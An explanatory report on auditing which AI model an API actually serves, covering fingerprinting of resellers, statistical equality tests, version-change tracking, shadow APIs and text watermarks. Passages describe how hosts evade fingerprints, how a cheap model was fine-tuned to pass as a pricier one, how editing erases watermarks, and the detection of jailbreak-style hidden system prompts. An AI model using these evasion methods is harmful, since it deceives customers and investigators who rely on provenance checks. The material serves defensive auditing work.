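In the best of eight simulated cases, which replayed stored answers, this test reached 95% power when the reseller substituted 15% of requests. The required rate was as high as 34% for other budget substitutes and ranged from 22% to 55% for substitutes of similar quality. A reseller that substitutes 10% of requests would probably escape detection in a single audit.

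Cost is unlikely to deter anyone from running an audit, since auditing an endpoint for GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 and preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total. Fang and colleagues also audited real resellers, whom they do not name. The table covers 28 endpoints on six platforms.

| Advertised model | Reference's disagreement with itself | Resellers' disagreement with the reference | Flagged / tested |
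|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3% | 4.3% to 47.9% | 4 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.2% to 43.8% | 2 / 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.6% | 6.8% to 17.4% | 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 0.9% to 4.4% | 0 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 3.0% to 8.3% | 0 / 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 2.5% to 5.7% | 0 / 3 |

Some of the seven flags are stronger evidence than others. One platform's endpoints for both Claude models disagreed with the reference on more than 40% of the questions, which is very hard to explain if they were serving the real models. Two of the Opus flags, at 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the threshold, and with 28 tests and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, one or two false alarms would not be surprising. The flags fit the economic motive, since Claude Opus and Sonnet were the most expensive models tested. Seven platforms sold these models at both a low and a higher price, and the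 low-priced endpoints disagreed with the reference on about 16% of questions on average, compared with 5% to 8% for the higher-priced ones.

A flag shows only that an endpoint answers differently from the reference. A substitute model could cause this, but so could a hidden instruction. When the researchers told the genuine Kimi K2 to give approximate answers, its answers differed from the reference on 20% of the questions and it failed the test.

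### What KBF needs and what it misses

KBF requires a reference endpoint that the auditor trusts. If the developer's own service ran a different model from the one it advertised, the auditor would use that model's answers as the standard, and an honest reseller might fail. Reference models also change over time. GLM-5 disagreed with its stored answers on 4.2% of the questions in March and 16.5% by September. An auditor using the March answers could have accused a reseller of a change that the developer had made.

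Stored answers can outlast a model, but an auditor who wants to recognise the retiring GPT-5 releases later has to collect answers from them while they are still available.

The test did not flag any of nine endpoints running quantised versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This is useful when the question is which model version an endpoint is serving, because quantisation alone won't lead to a false accusation, but it doesn't help a customer who paid for full precision and got a quantised model. Tests that compare whole distributions of output are often better at detecting such differences, though they are also more likely to flag harmless ones.

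A reseller that recognises the audit questions could also pass them to the genuine model and cheat only its ordinary customers. LLMmap is more vulnerable to this because its eight questions are public and the same for every model. KBF lets each auditor generate private questions and replace them regularly. Fang and colleagues tested KBF on five models with the questions reworded in four ways, one of which sent ordinary-looking questions one at a time. Detection was perfect in each case, but they do not claim that KBF is secure against a reseller who can recognise every question.

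### Hosts that adapt to the test

Nasery and colleagues found in 2025 that most published fingerprints fail against a host who adapts to them. They recommend using questions that look natural, planting answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, and checking ownership without relying on an exact, memorised reply. Each fingerprint should also be independent of the others, so that a host who discovers one can't use it to find the rest.

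Some later designs follow this advice. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) spreads the fingerprint over several natural-looking prompts. In one experiment, a host obtained half of the fingerprint samples and trained the model to stop responding to them. The leaked samples stopped working, but the secret ones still produced the expected answer at least 70% of the time with a four-way split of the fingerprint and at least 80% with an eight-way split. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) takes its fingerprint from the model's internal computation, which ordinary customers can't observe. A host who knew the full method but not the owner's private test questions could not push the similarity below the detection threshold, and stronger attempts badly damaged one of the two models tested.

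LLMPrint also depended on keeping its exact prompts and word pairs secret. Hosts who had them could evade it completely, while hosts who knew only the general approach almost always failed.

Adaptation can also produce false matches. Fang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a 2026 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a cheaper model to pass fingerprint tests as a more expensive model. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, because a host can't train a substitute on questions it hasn't seen.

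An endpoint that shows no planted fingerprint may still be running a copied model, because the host may have removed the fingerprint. A clear match on secret pairs is still strong evidence of copying if the owner can show when the pairs were created and that nobody else had them. Every test reveals its questions to the host, so an owner who expects to test more than once needs to keep some questions unused.

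## Testing whether an API serves the model and version it names

An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model's endpoint. An auditor can test the endpoint with specially chosen questions, as KBF and LLMmap do, or send ordinary requests and compare the whole range of answers with what the claimed model would produce.

Given a prompt $x$, the claimed model answers $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$, and the endpoint does so with probability $Q(y \mid x)$. If the endpoint runs the claimed model with the same settings, the two distributions are the same. There are too many possible answers to compare the distributions directly, so the auditor samples answers from both and uses a two-sample test to judge whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

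### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a cheap audit. The auditor picks about 25 prompts, such as the opening words of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue, and sends each one to the endpoint about ten times. The auditor then collects the same number of answers from a trusted reference. For an open model, the reference can be the developer's published weights running on the auditor's own hardware. To check whether an endpoint has changed, the auditor can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

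A program compares the answers to each prompt in pairs. Let $s(y,y')$ be the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. If $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the reference and $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[s(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[s(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(p,q)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. Suppose two reference answers match at 40% of positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 44%, and a mixed pair matches at only 30%. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.44 − 0.60 = 0.24. If both batches came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the program shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times and recalculates it.

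In simulations with a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit ones. The test almost always detected the complete replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family. It missed about a quarter of swaps between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

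In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimisation that would alter the output.

A flag does not show why an endpoint differs. Perplexity's endpoint for Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers still resembled Llama's and were simply less varied, which a different sampling setting could explain. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse either, since the distance between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the difference in their coding test scores. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, though the paper states that nobody shared the work with any provider before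 publication.

### One answer per prompt

A provider could notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each of 100 ordinary user prompts once. They also generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the claimed model.

The auditor scores each answer by how unusual its words are. At each step in the answer, the local model ranks all possible next tokens, with the most likely ranked 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer. The auditor then compares the endpoint's answer with the 100 local ones. If 37 of them have lower scores, its position is 0.37.

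If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. A different model's answers tend to bunch up, often near 1 because the local model finds them strange. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. If $u_k$ is the $k$th smallest of $n$ positions, it is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

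If the positions were evenly spaced, the $k$th would fall at $(k-0.5)/n$, so large gaps from that value are evidence that the endpoint is not serving the model it names.

Zhu and colleagues measured average power across substitution rates from 0 to 100%. Their test averaged 0.39 against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, while Model Equality Testing averaged 0.21. Both averaged less than 0.1 against the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral 7B, so neither is much use to a customer who suspects mild quantisation. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits were much easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90.

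The two tests mostly agreed on commercial endpoints. The one exception was a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, which Model Equality Testing rejected every time and the rank test rejected only 19% of the time. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing rejected the endpoint 21% of the time.

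The rank test requires the claimed model's weights and the hardware to run them, so auditors can't use it to check an endpoint for Claude or GPT. Model Equality Testing can be used to check such an endpoint if the auditor trusts the developer's own endpoint as a reference.

### Why one reference isn't enough

Both tests check whether the endpoint matches one particular setup of the model. But honest providers run the same weights in different ways. They choose different default temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens at different cut-offs, or add a system prompt. Some apply penalties that make the model less likely to repeat tokens. Each of these choices changes the distribution of answers, and providers document few of them.

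A system prompt alone can therefore cause such a test to wrongly flag an honest provider, as in the measurements that Parikh cites. To avoid this, *AgentProv* (2026) examines how models use tools instead of what they write. It gives the model a task and a set of tools, then compares the tools it chooses with those a trusted reference chooses. The method detected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested.

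Another solution is to test against a collection of honest setups and raise an alarm only if none of them could explain the answers. Statisticians call such a collection a composite null hypothesis. This approach reduces false accusations, but widening the collection also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to escape detection.

### Counting the answers that don't fit

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the company TokenRhythm Technologies propose a test that loses less power this way. It relies on a difference in how answers change. When an honest provider uses a new temperature or system prompt, all of an endpoint's answers shift together, whereas diverting 10% of requests to a cheaper model leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few odd ones.

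**Scoring each answer.** The auditor sends 200 different prompts once each, then runs the returned answers through a local copy of the claimed model. At position $t$ and temperature $T$, the model gives the token that appears, $y_t$, a probability $q_{t,T}(y_t)$. The token's surprisal is $s_t(T) = -\log q_{t,T}(y_t)$, which is high when the token was unlikely. The model's probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that position, $H_t(T)$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2(T)$. The score for an answer of $L$ tokens is

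$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

The score measures how much more surprising the answer is than the model's own answers would be, in standard deviations. Suppose the expected total surprisal is 30 and the variances add up to 36, so one standard deviation is 6. An answer with a total of 33 scores 0.5, which is ordinary, while one with a total of 51 scores 3.5, which is very unusual for this model.

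**Fitting the temperature.** The auditor doesn't know the provider's settings, so the program tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{200} z_r(T)\right|.$$

If a provider's settings make every answer slightly more surprising, a higher fitted temperature removes most of the effect. A few answers from another model barely change the fit. In one test, diverting 10% of requests raised the fitted temperature only from 0.85 to 0.87. Without fitting the temperature, the method had no power in three of the four test settings that Mei and colleagues tried.

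The program counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest answers would include about 0.3 of these on average. Real settings produce more, so the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations, including several penalties. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the auditor flags an endpoint only if its count is higher.

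Mei and colleagues tested this on real endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They used either answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature or answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The substitute for Qwen was its previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the substitute for Gemma was a cheaper model from the same family.

| Setting | Threshold (out of 200) | Highest false positive rate at any honest endpoint | Power at 10% substitution: 200 requests | 400 requests |
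|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 7 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, default settings | 5 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short answers | 8 | 0.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, default settings | 5 | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The false positive rates come from 26 endpoints, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. Mei and colleagues classed these as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. They had no proof of which weights were running, although the low rates would be surprising if many providers were cheating.

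A flag is stronger evidence than a pass. In the top row, a flag is about nine times more probable if the endpoint diverts 10% of requests than if it diverts none, even at the highest false positive rate. But the test misses this substitution two times out of three, so a pass lowers the odds that it is happening by only about 30%.

Mei and colleagues calibrated Model Equality Testing and the rank test to tolerate the same honest configurations. Neither test then detected any of the substitutions in the two short-answer settings. Mei and colleagues had developed a rival method and had adapted both tests, but a separate check on Qwen with the original ten answers per prompt gave the same result for Model Equality Testing.

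### An older release that passed

The Qwen results also depended on who served the substitute. Mei and colleagues collected answers from Qwen3.6-27B through an independent provider and through the developer's own platform. With default settings and 10% substitution, the test detected the independent provider's version 69% of the time and the developer platform's version 0% of the time. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help, and even at 25% substitution the test detected the developer platform's version only 7% of the time. On short answers, it detected that version 42% of the time.

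An auditor who had tested only the independent provider's copy would have greatly overestimated the test's power. The result matters especially because quietly keeping an old release running is one of the likelier kinds of substitution. Models from another developer were much easier to detect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 10% of requests, the test detected it almost every time in all four settings.

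The collection of honest setups can also be too narrow. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties, the false positive rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with default settings. Such a flag correctly identifies an unusual service, but a customer would be wrong to take it as proof of a cheaper model.

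Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The audit gives a yes-or-no answer but doesn't estimate the share of requests diverted. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method that estimates that share from returned text after a small pilot predicts how difficult the audit will be.

### Shadow APIs

Outsiders have also audited unofficial resellers of closed models, which have no published weights to compare the answers with. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, call these resellers shadow APIs. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions the developer doesn't serve, and they don't document where they send the requests.

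Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. The researchers audited three in depth, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

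LLMmap identified a different model from the one claimed for 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%. For another three, it identified the claimed model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The team checked the error rates by building six endpoints whose models they knew, three serving the model they claimed and three serving a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 endpoints that all served the claimed model would produce fewer than one failure on average.

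Some of the 11 failures are weaker evidence of substitution than others. In seven, LLMmap identified another model from the same developer, and in two of those the model was larger and more expensive, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has no obvious reason to substitute a more expensive model, and LLMmap is known to confuse closely related models. The 3% figure also comes from a few controlled endpoints. When Fang and colleagues varied the settings, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model much more often.

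Even a match to an unrelated model can mislead. LLMmap identified two services' GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official endpoint on a competition mathematics test. A model that small would be expected to score much lower, so GLM-4-9B may just have been the closest entry on LLMmap's list. The evidence of substitution is stronger for one service's GPT-4o-mini endpoint, which LLMmap identified as Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy fell sharply on the same mathematics test, and Model Equality Testing rejected it on both benchmarks.

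Passing an identity check did not guarantee the same service either. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

The audit paper cautions that a fingerprint match supports a claim about the model behind an endpoint but doesn't establish it, and that a mismatch doesn't prove the operator meant to deceive. It doesn't extend its findings to the 14 services left unaudited. The measurements date from September to December 2025, and these services can change suppliers without notice. For researchers who use such an endpoint anyway, the paper recommends repeating a few identity checks daily and publishing the raw responses.

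### Detecting a silent change of version

An auditor can also compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, which doesn't require the model's weights and so works for closed models. But the endpoint could change on any day, so the auditor has to keep testing, which is expensive.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced each test to almost nothing. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities that the endpoint reports for the likeliest tokens. These figures vary slightly from request to request, so the method averages them over a number of requests. If token $i$ has an average log-probability of $\bar{a}_i$ in one period and $\bar{b}_i$ in another, the difference over $m$ tokens is

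$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|.$$

Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens average −0.4, −1.6 and −2.3 one week, and −1.9, −0.3 and −4.0 the next. The averages differ by 1.5, 1.3 and 1.7, so the mean difference, $S$, is 1.5, far more than ordinary variation would normally cause. A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantisation usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly changes its response to any prompt.

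To measure sensitivity, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange, which contains 58 altered versions of each of five models, or 290 in total. The versions were made by fine-tuning a model on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect a change when about 0.1% of the weights were deleted, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half were deleted. All the methods had difficulty detecting fine-tuning done with LoRA, which makes much smaller changes to the weights.

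Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter reported log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method called B3IT that uses only the returned text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If their scores differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the leading token's probability (ignoring all other tokens) is

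$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When two tokens tie exactly, $\delta$ is 0 and each appears half the time, however low the temperature. If a tiny change to the model raises $\delta$ to 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the leading token appears 99.995% of the time. A prompt for which one token is clearly the most likely would give the same answer before and after such a change.

To find near-ties, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and variation between requests make them common in practice. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

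The auditor records 50 answers to each of five prompts and later takes three new answers per prompt for each check. Three answers to one prompt would be weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The auditor makes a false alarm much less likely by averaging over five prompts and waiting to see whether a difference lasts.

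The table compares these methods by the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The 2026 tests used nine models and included smaller changes, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

| Method | Tests | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 2025 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
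| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.67 | $146 |
| B3IT | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

### Changes found on live endpoints

The 2025 team tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

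No outside record confirms these 37 changes, and some may have been harmless. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. At one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software labelled them.

The 2026 team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many weights. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

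The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes a similar redirection planned for 14 September 2026. From that date, DeepSeek would answer requests for V4 Pro with the cheaper V4.1 Flash and charge the lower price. The redirection is announced, so it isn't deceptive, but an incident report based on the requested model name would still record the wrong model.

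Providers can also change a service by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of faults in its serving infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company identified them. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. To a customer, a fault that affects a minority of requests resembles partial substitution. Customers who happened to get only normal answers would have had no reason to complain.

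### From an endpoint to a single answer

All these tests show how an endpoint responded to the auditor during a particular period. Regular monitoring can narrow down when a change happened, but only if the monitoring began before the change.

Even a correct finding about the right week doesn't identify the model behind one answer. With 10% substitution in the Qwen short-answer tests, about 20 of the 200 answers came from the older release, but in two-thirds of the audits no more than seven answers scored above 3. Most of the older model's answers therefore looked normal, and an auditor could not have recognised one of them on its own. *DiFR* (2025) notes that Model Equality Testing and the rank test check only whether outputs are statistically consistent with a model's distribution. They don't use the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, so they can't check whether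 the model would have produced that exact answer to that request.

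## Watermarks in generated text

A watermark is a signal that the provider's software places in a text while the model writes it. The software uses a secret key to influence which of several suitable tokens it picks, and whoever holds the key can later look for the pattern. An investigator can therefore test a single answer, even after the model has been retired, without querying an endpoint or collecting writing samples. However, the provider must have had watermarking switched on when the text was generated, and in most cases the provider also controls the test.

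Normally the software uses a random number to choose each token. To leave a watermark, it replaces that number with one calculated from the key and the last few tokens, using a hash function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the key and the preceding words determine which one appears. Different preceding words may lead to the other choice, so readers don't notice a preference. A detector with the key can recalculate the number at each position and check whether the text follows it more often than chance would explain.

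### The green-list test

In the scheme that researchers have studied most, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the software uses the calculated number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step. It then adds a small bonus $\delta$ to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. The bonus has little effect when the model has little choice of token, so watermarks are weak there. If the green tokens have a combined probability of 50%, a bonus of 0.62 raises it to 65%. But if one red token has a probability of 99% and the green tokens share the remaining 1%, the same bonus raises their share only to 1.8%.

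The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, give the standard test. If $g$ of $T$ tokens are green, and unmarked text has a share $p_0$ of green tokens, then

$$z = \frac{g - p_0T}{\sqrt{T p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.07. For a false positive rate of 1%, the detector reports a watermark only when $z$ exceeds 2.33, which takes at least 117 green tokens. A text with 130 has $z = 30/7.07 = 4.24$, so the detector reports a watermark. If someone then edits the text and the count falls to 112, $z$ is only 1.70, a score that about one in 22 unmarked texts would reach, and the detector no longer reports a watermark.

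### Aaronson's scheme

The green list makes some tokens likelier than the model would have made them. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. The key and the preceding tokens give every token $i$ in the vocabulary a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token the probability $p_i$, the software picks the token with the highest value of

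$$u_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and a number of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 40% and a number of 0.8. The values are $0.5^{1/0.6} = 0.32$ and $0.8^{1/0.4} = 0.57$, so the software picks "grey". Over all possible numbers, it still picks "overcast" exactly 60% of the time.

The chosen tokens tend to have numbers close to 1, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-u)$ for each token in the text. It doesn't need the model's probabilities. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens total about 200, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 234. In watermarked text, if every token were a choice between two equally likely words, the average contribution would be 1.5 and the total about 300. A token that was certain to appear contributes 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

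The scheme's main drawback is that, with a fixed key, the same prompt tends to produce the same reply, because the key removes the randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Meta that uses two keys to restore some variety.

### SynthID-Text's tournaments

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic adapted it for Claude. SynthID-Text picks each token through a tournament, which Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains step by step. The software draws $2^m$ candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. The key and the preceding tokens determine each token's score, either 0 or 1, for each of $m$ rounds. In round one, the software pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners for round two using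 new scores, and repeats this until one token remains.

For example, a two-round tournament might draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". If "grey" scores 0 in the first round and the other two words score 1, "overcast" and "windy" advance. The word with the higher second-round score then wins.

Winners have more 1s than chance would produce. If two different tokens meet, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four, so the winner's average score is 0.75. If two copies of the same token meet, the average stays at 0.5. With model probabilities $p_i$, the average first-round score of a winner is therefore

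$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

This gives 0.625 for two equally likely tokens but only 0.505 when one has a probability of 99%. Later rounds add less evidence because the remaining candidates are more alike. The simplest detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text.

In this configuration, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible scores. The effect on quality appears to be small. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, applied the published method to two open models and found that it changed the quality of the models' prose no more than a new random seed did. On programming problems, it did not measurably change one model's success rate and lowered the other's by 3.1 percentage points.

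### Who marks text in late 2026

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Regulators, police, media, researchers and similar bodies that apply, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; API text if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
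| Mistral | Nearly all output of its Vibe assistant; API text if the customer switches it on | Anyone, through a public web page |
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for text in September 2026, according to Nemecek and colleagues |

Anthropic's coverage is the broadest. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every Fable and Mythos release since version 5, the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models from 4.5 onwards, and the much older Opus 3. Most of these models also watermark their text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar sampling settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

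OpenAI took a regional approach to text watermarking. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that nothing changes by default outside the EU, though API customers in any country can switch the watermark on for selected models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

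OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, combines a division of the vocabulary with Aaronson's principle. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain that the software uses the key to sort tokens into blocks and give each block a random value. It then shifts probability towards blocks with high values, while keeping every token's original probability on average and removing at most a set fraction of the randomness, or entropy, in each choice. Because some randomness remains, the same prompt can still produce different replies.

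Leaving some choices to chance also gives the detector less evidence. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, a share $n^{-p}$ of them still carries the watermark after editing, and the model departs from its likeliest token with probability $n^{-q}$. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, as $n$ grows without limit, detecting Aaronson's watermark is possible when $2p + q < 1$, while detecting the basic form of textGrain requires $2p + 2q < 1$. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.3, only Aaronson's watermark is detectable. In a text of 10,000 tokens, those values mean that about 6% of the tokens are still marked and the model departs from its likeliest token about 6% of the time. The proof doesn't give the error rate for a text of any particular length.

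### Length, editing and subject

OpenAI published test results at a false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics than for psychology. OpenAI reported that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

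Nemecek and colleagues measured much lower detection rates for SynthID-Text. With the simple averaging detector and the same false positive rate, they found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. These results don't show which scheme is better, because the models, subjects and detectors all differed. They also come from small open models, so they don't establish the detection rate for Claude or Gemini.

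Editing damages a watermark so much because each watermarked choice depends on the tokens before it. If a scheme uses one preceding token, changing a word disrupts two positions, its own and the next. SynthID-Text and textGrain use four preceding tokens, so one change can disrupt five positions. If someone changes a random quarter of the tokens, 56% of positions ($0.75^2$) stay intact with one preceding token, and 24% ($0.75^5$) with four.

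In the green-list example, the original text had 30 more green tokens than chance would produce. If the green list depends on one preceding token, about 17 of those 30 would survive these edits, giving a $z$ of 2.4, just over the threshold. If it depends on four, only about 7 would survive, giving a $z$ of 1.0. Designers accept this fragility because using more preceding tokens makes a watermark harder to forge.

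Watermarks are particularly hard to detect in code. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, the detector gave a marked program a higher score than an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and most were short. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing, because changing one term may break a program. The commands an AI agent sends to its tools are often just as rigid, so a watermark is unlikely to show which model took an action, though it might show which provider's service wrote the agent's emails.

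These detection rates determine how much evidence a missing watermark provides. Suppose an investigator knows that a provider was marking its text, and the passage is 200 tokens of unedited psychology text. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of $0.20/0.99$, or about 0.2, so it lowers the odds that the provider's model wrote the passage to about a fifth. If someone changed a quarter of the words and the detection rate was 17%, the ratio is $0.83/0.99$, or 0.84, and a negative result barely changes the odds.

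### When the false positive rate is wrong

A positive result from a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80% has a likelihood ratio of 80, but only if the 1% is accurate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that stated false positive rates are often inaccurate.

Many schemes guarantee the false-positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider normally uses one key for everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a provider that drew one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%. With a green list, a bad key makes common word pairs such as "of the" or "in the" green, so they count as evidence of a watermark in everybody's writing.

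Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each scheme, with up to 10,000 unmarked passages from each of 12 collections. For the green-list scheme, up to 14.7% of keys had false positive rates above 1.5%, depending on the collection. For textGrain, which the team rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, at most 4.5% of keys did, though some had more than twice the advertised false positive rate.

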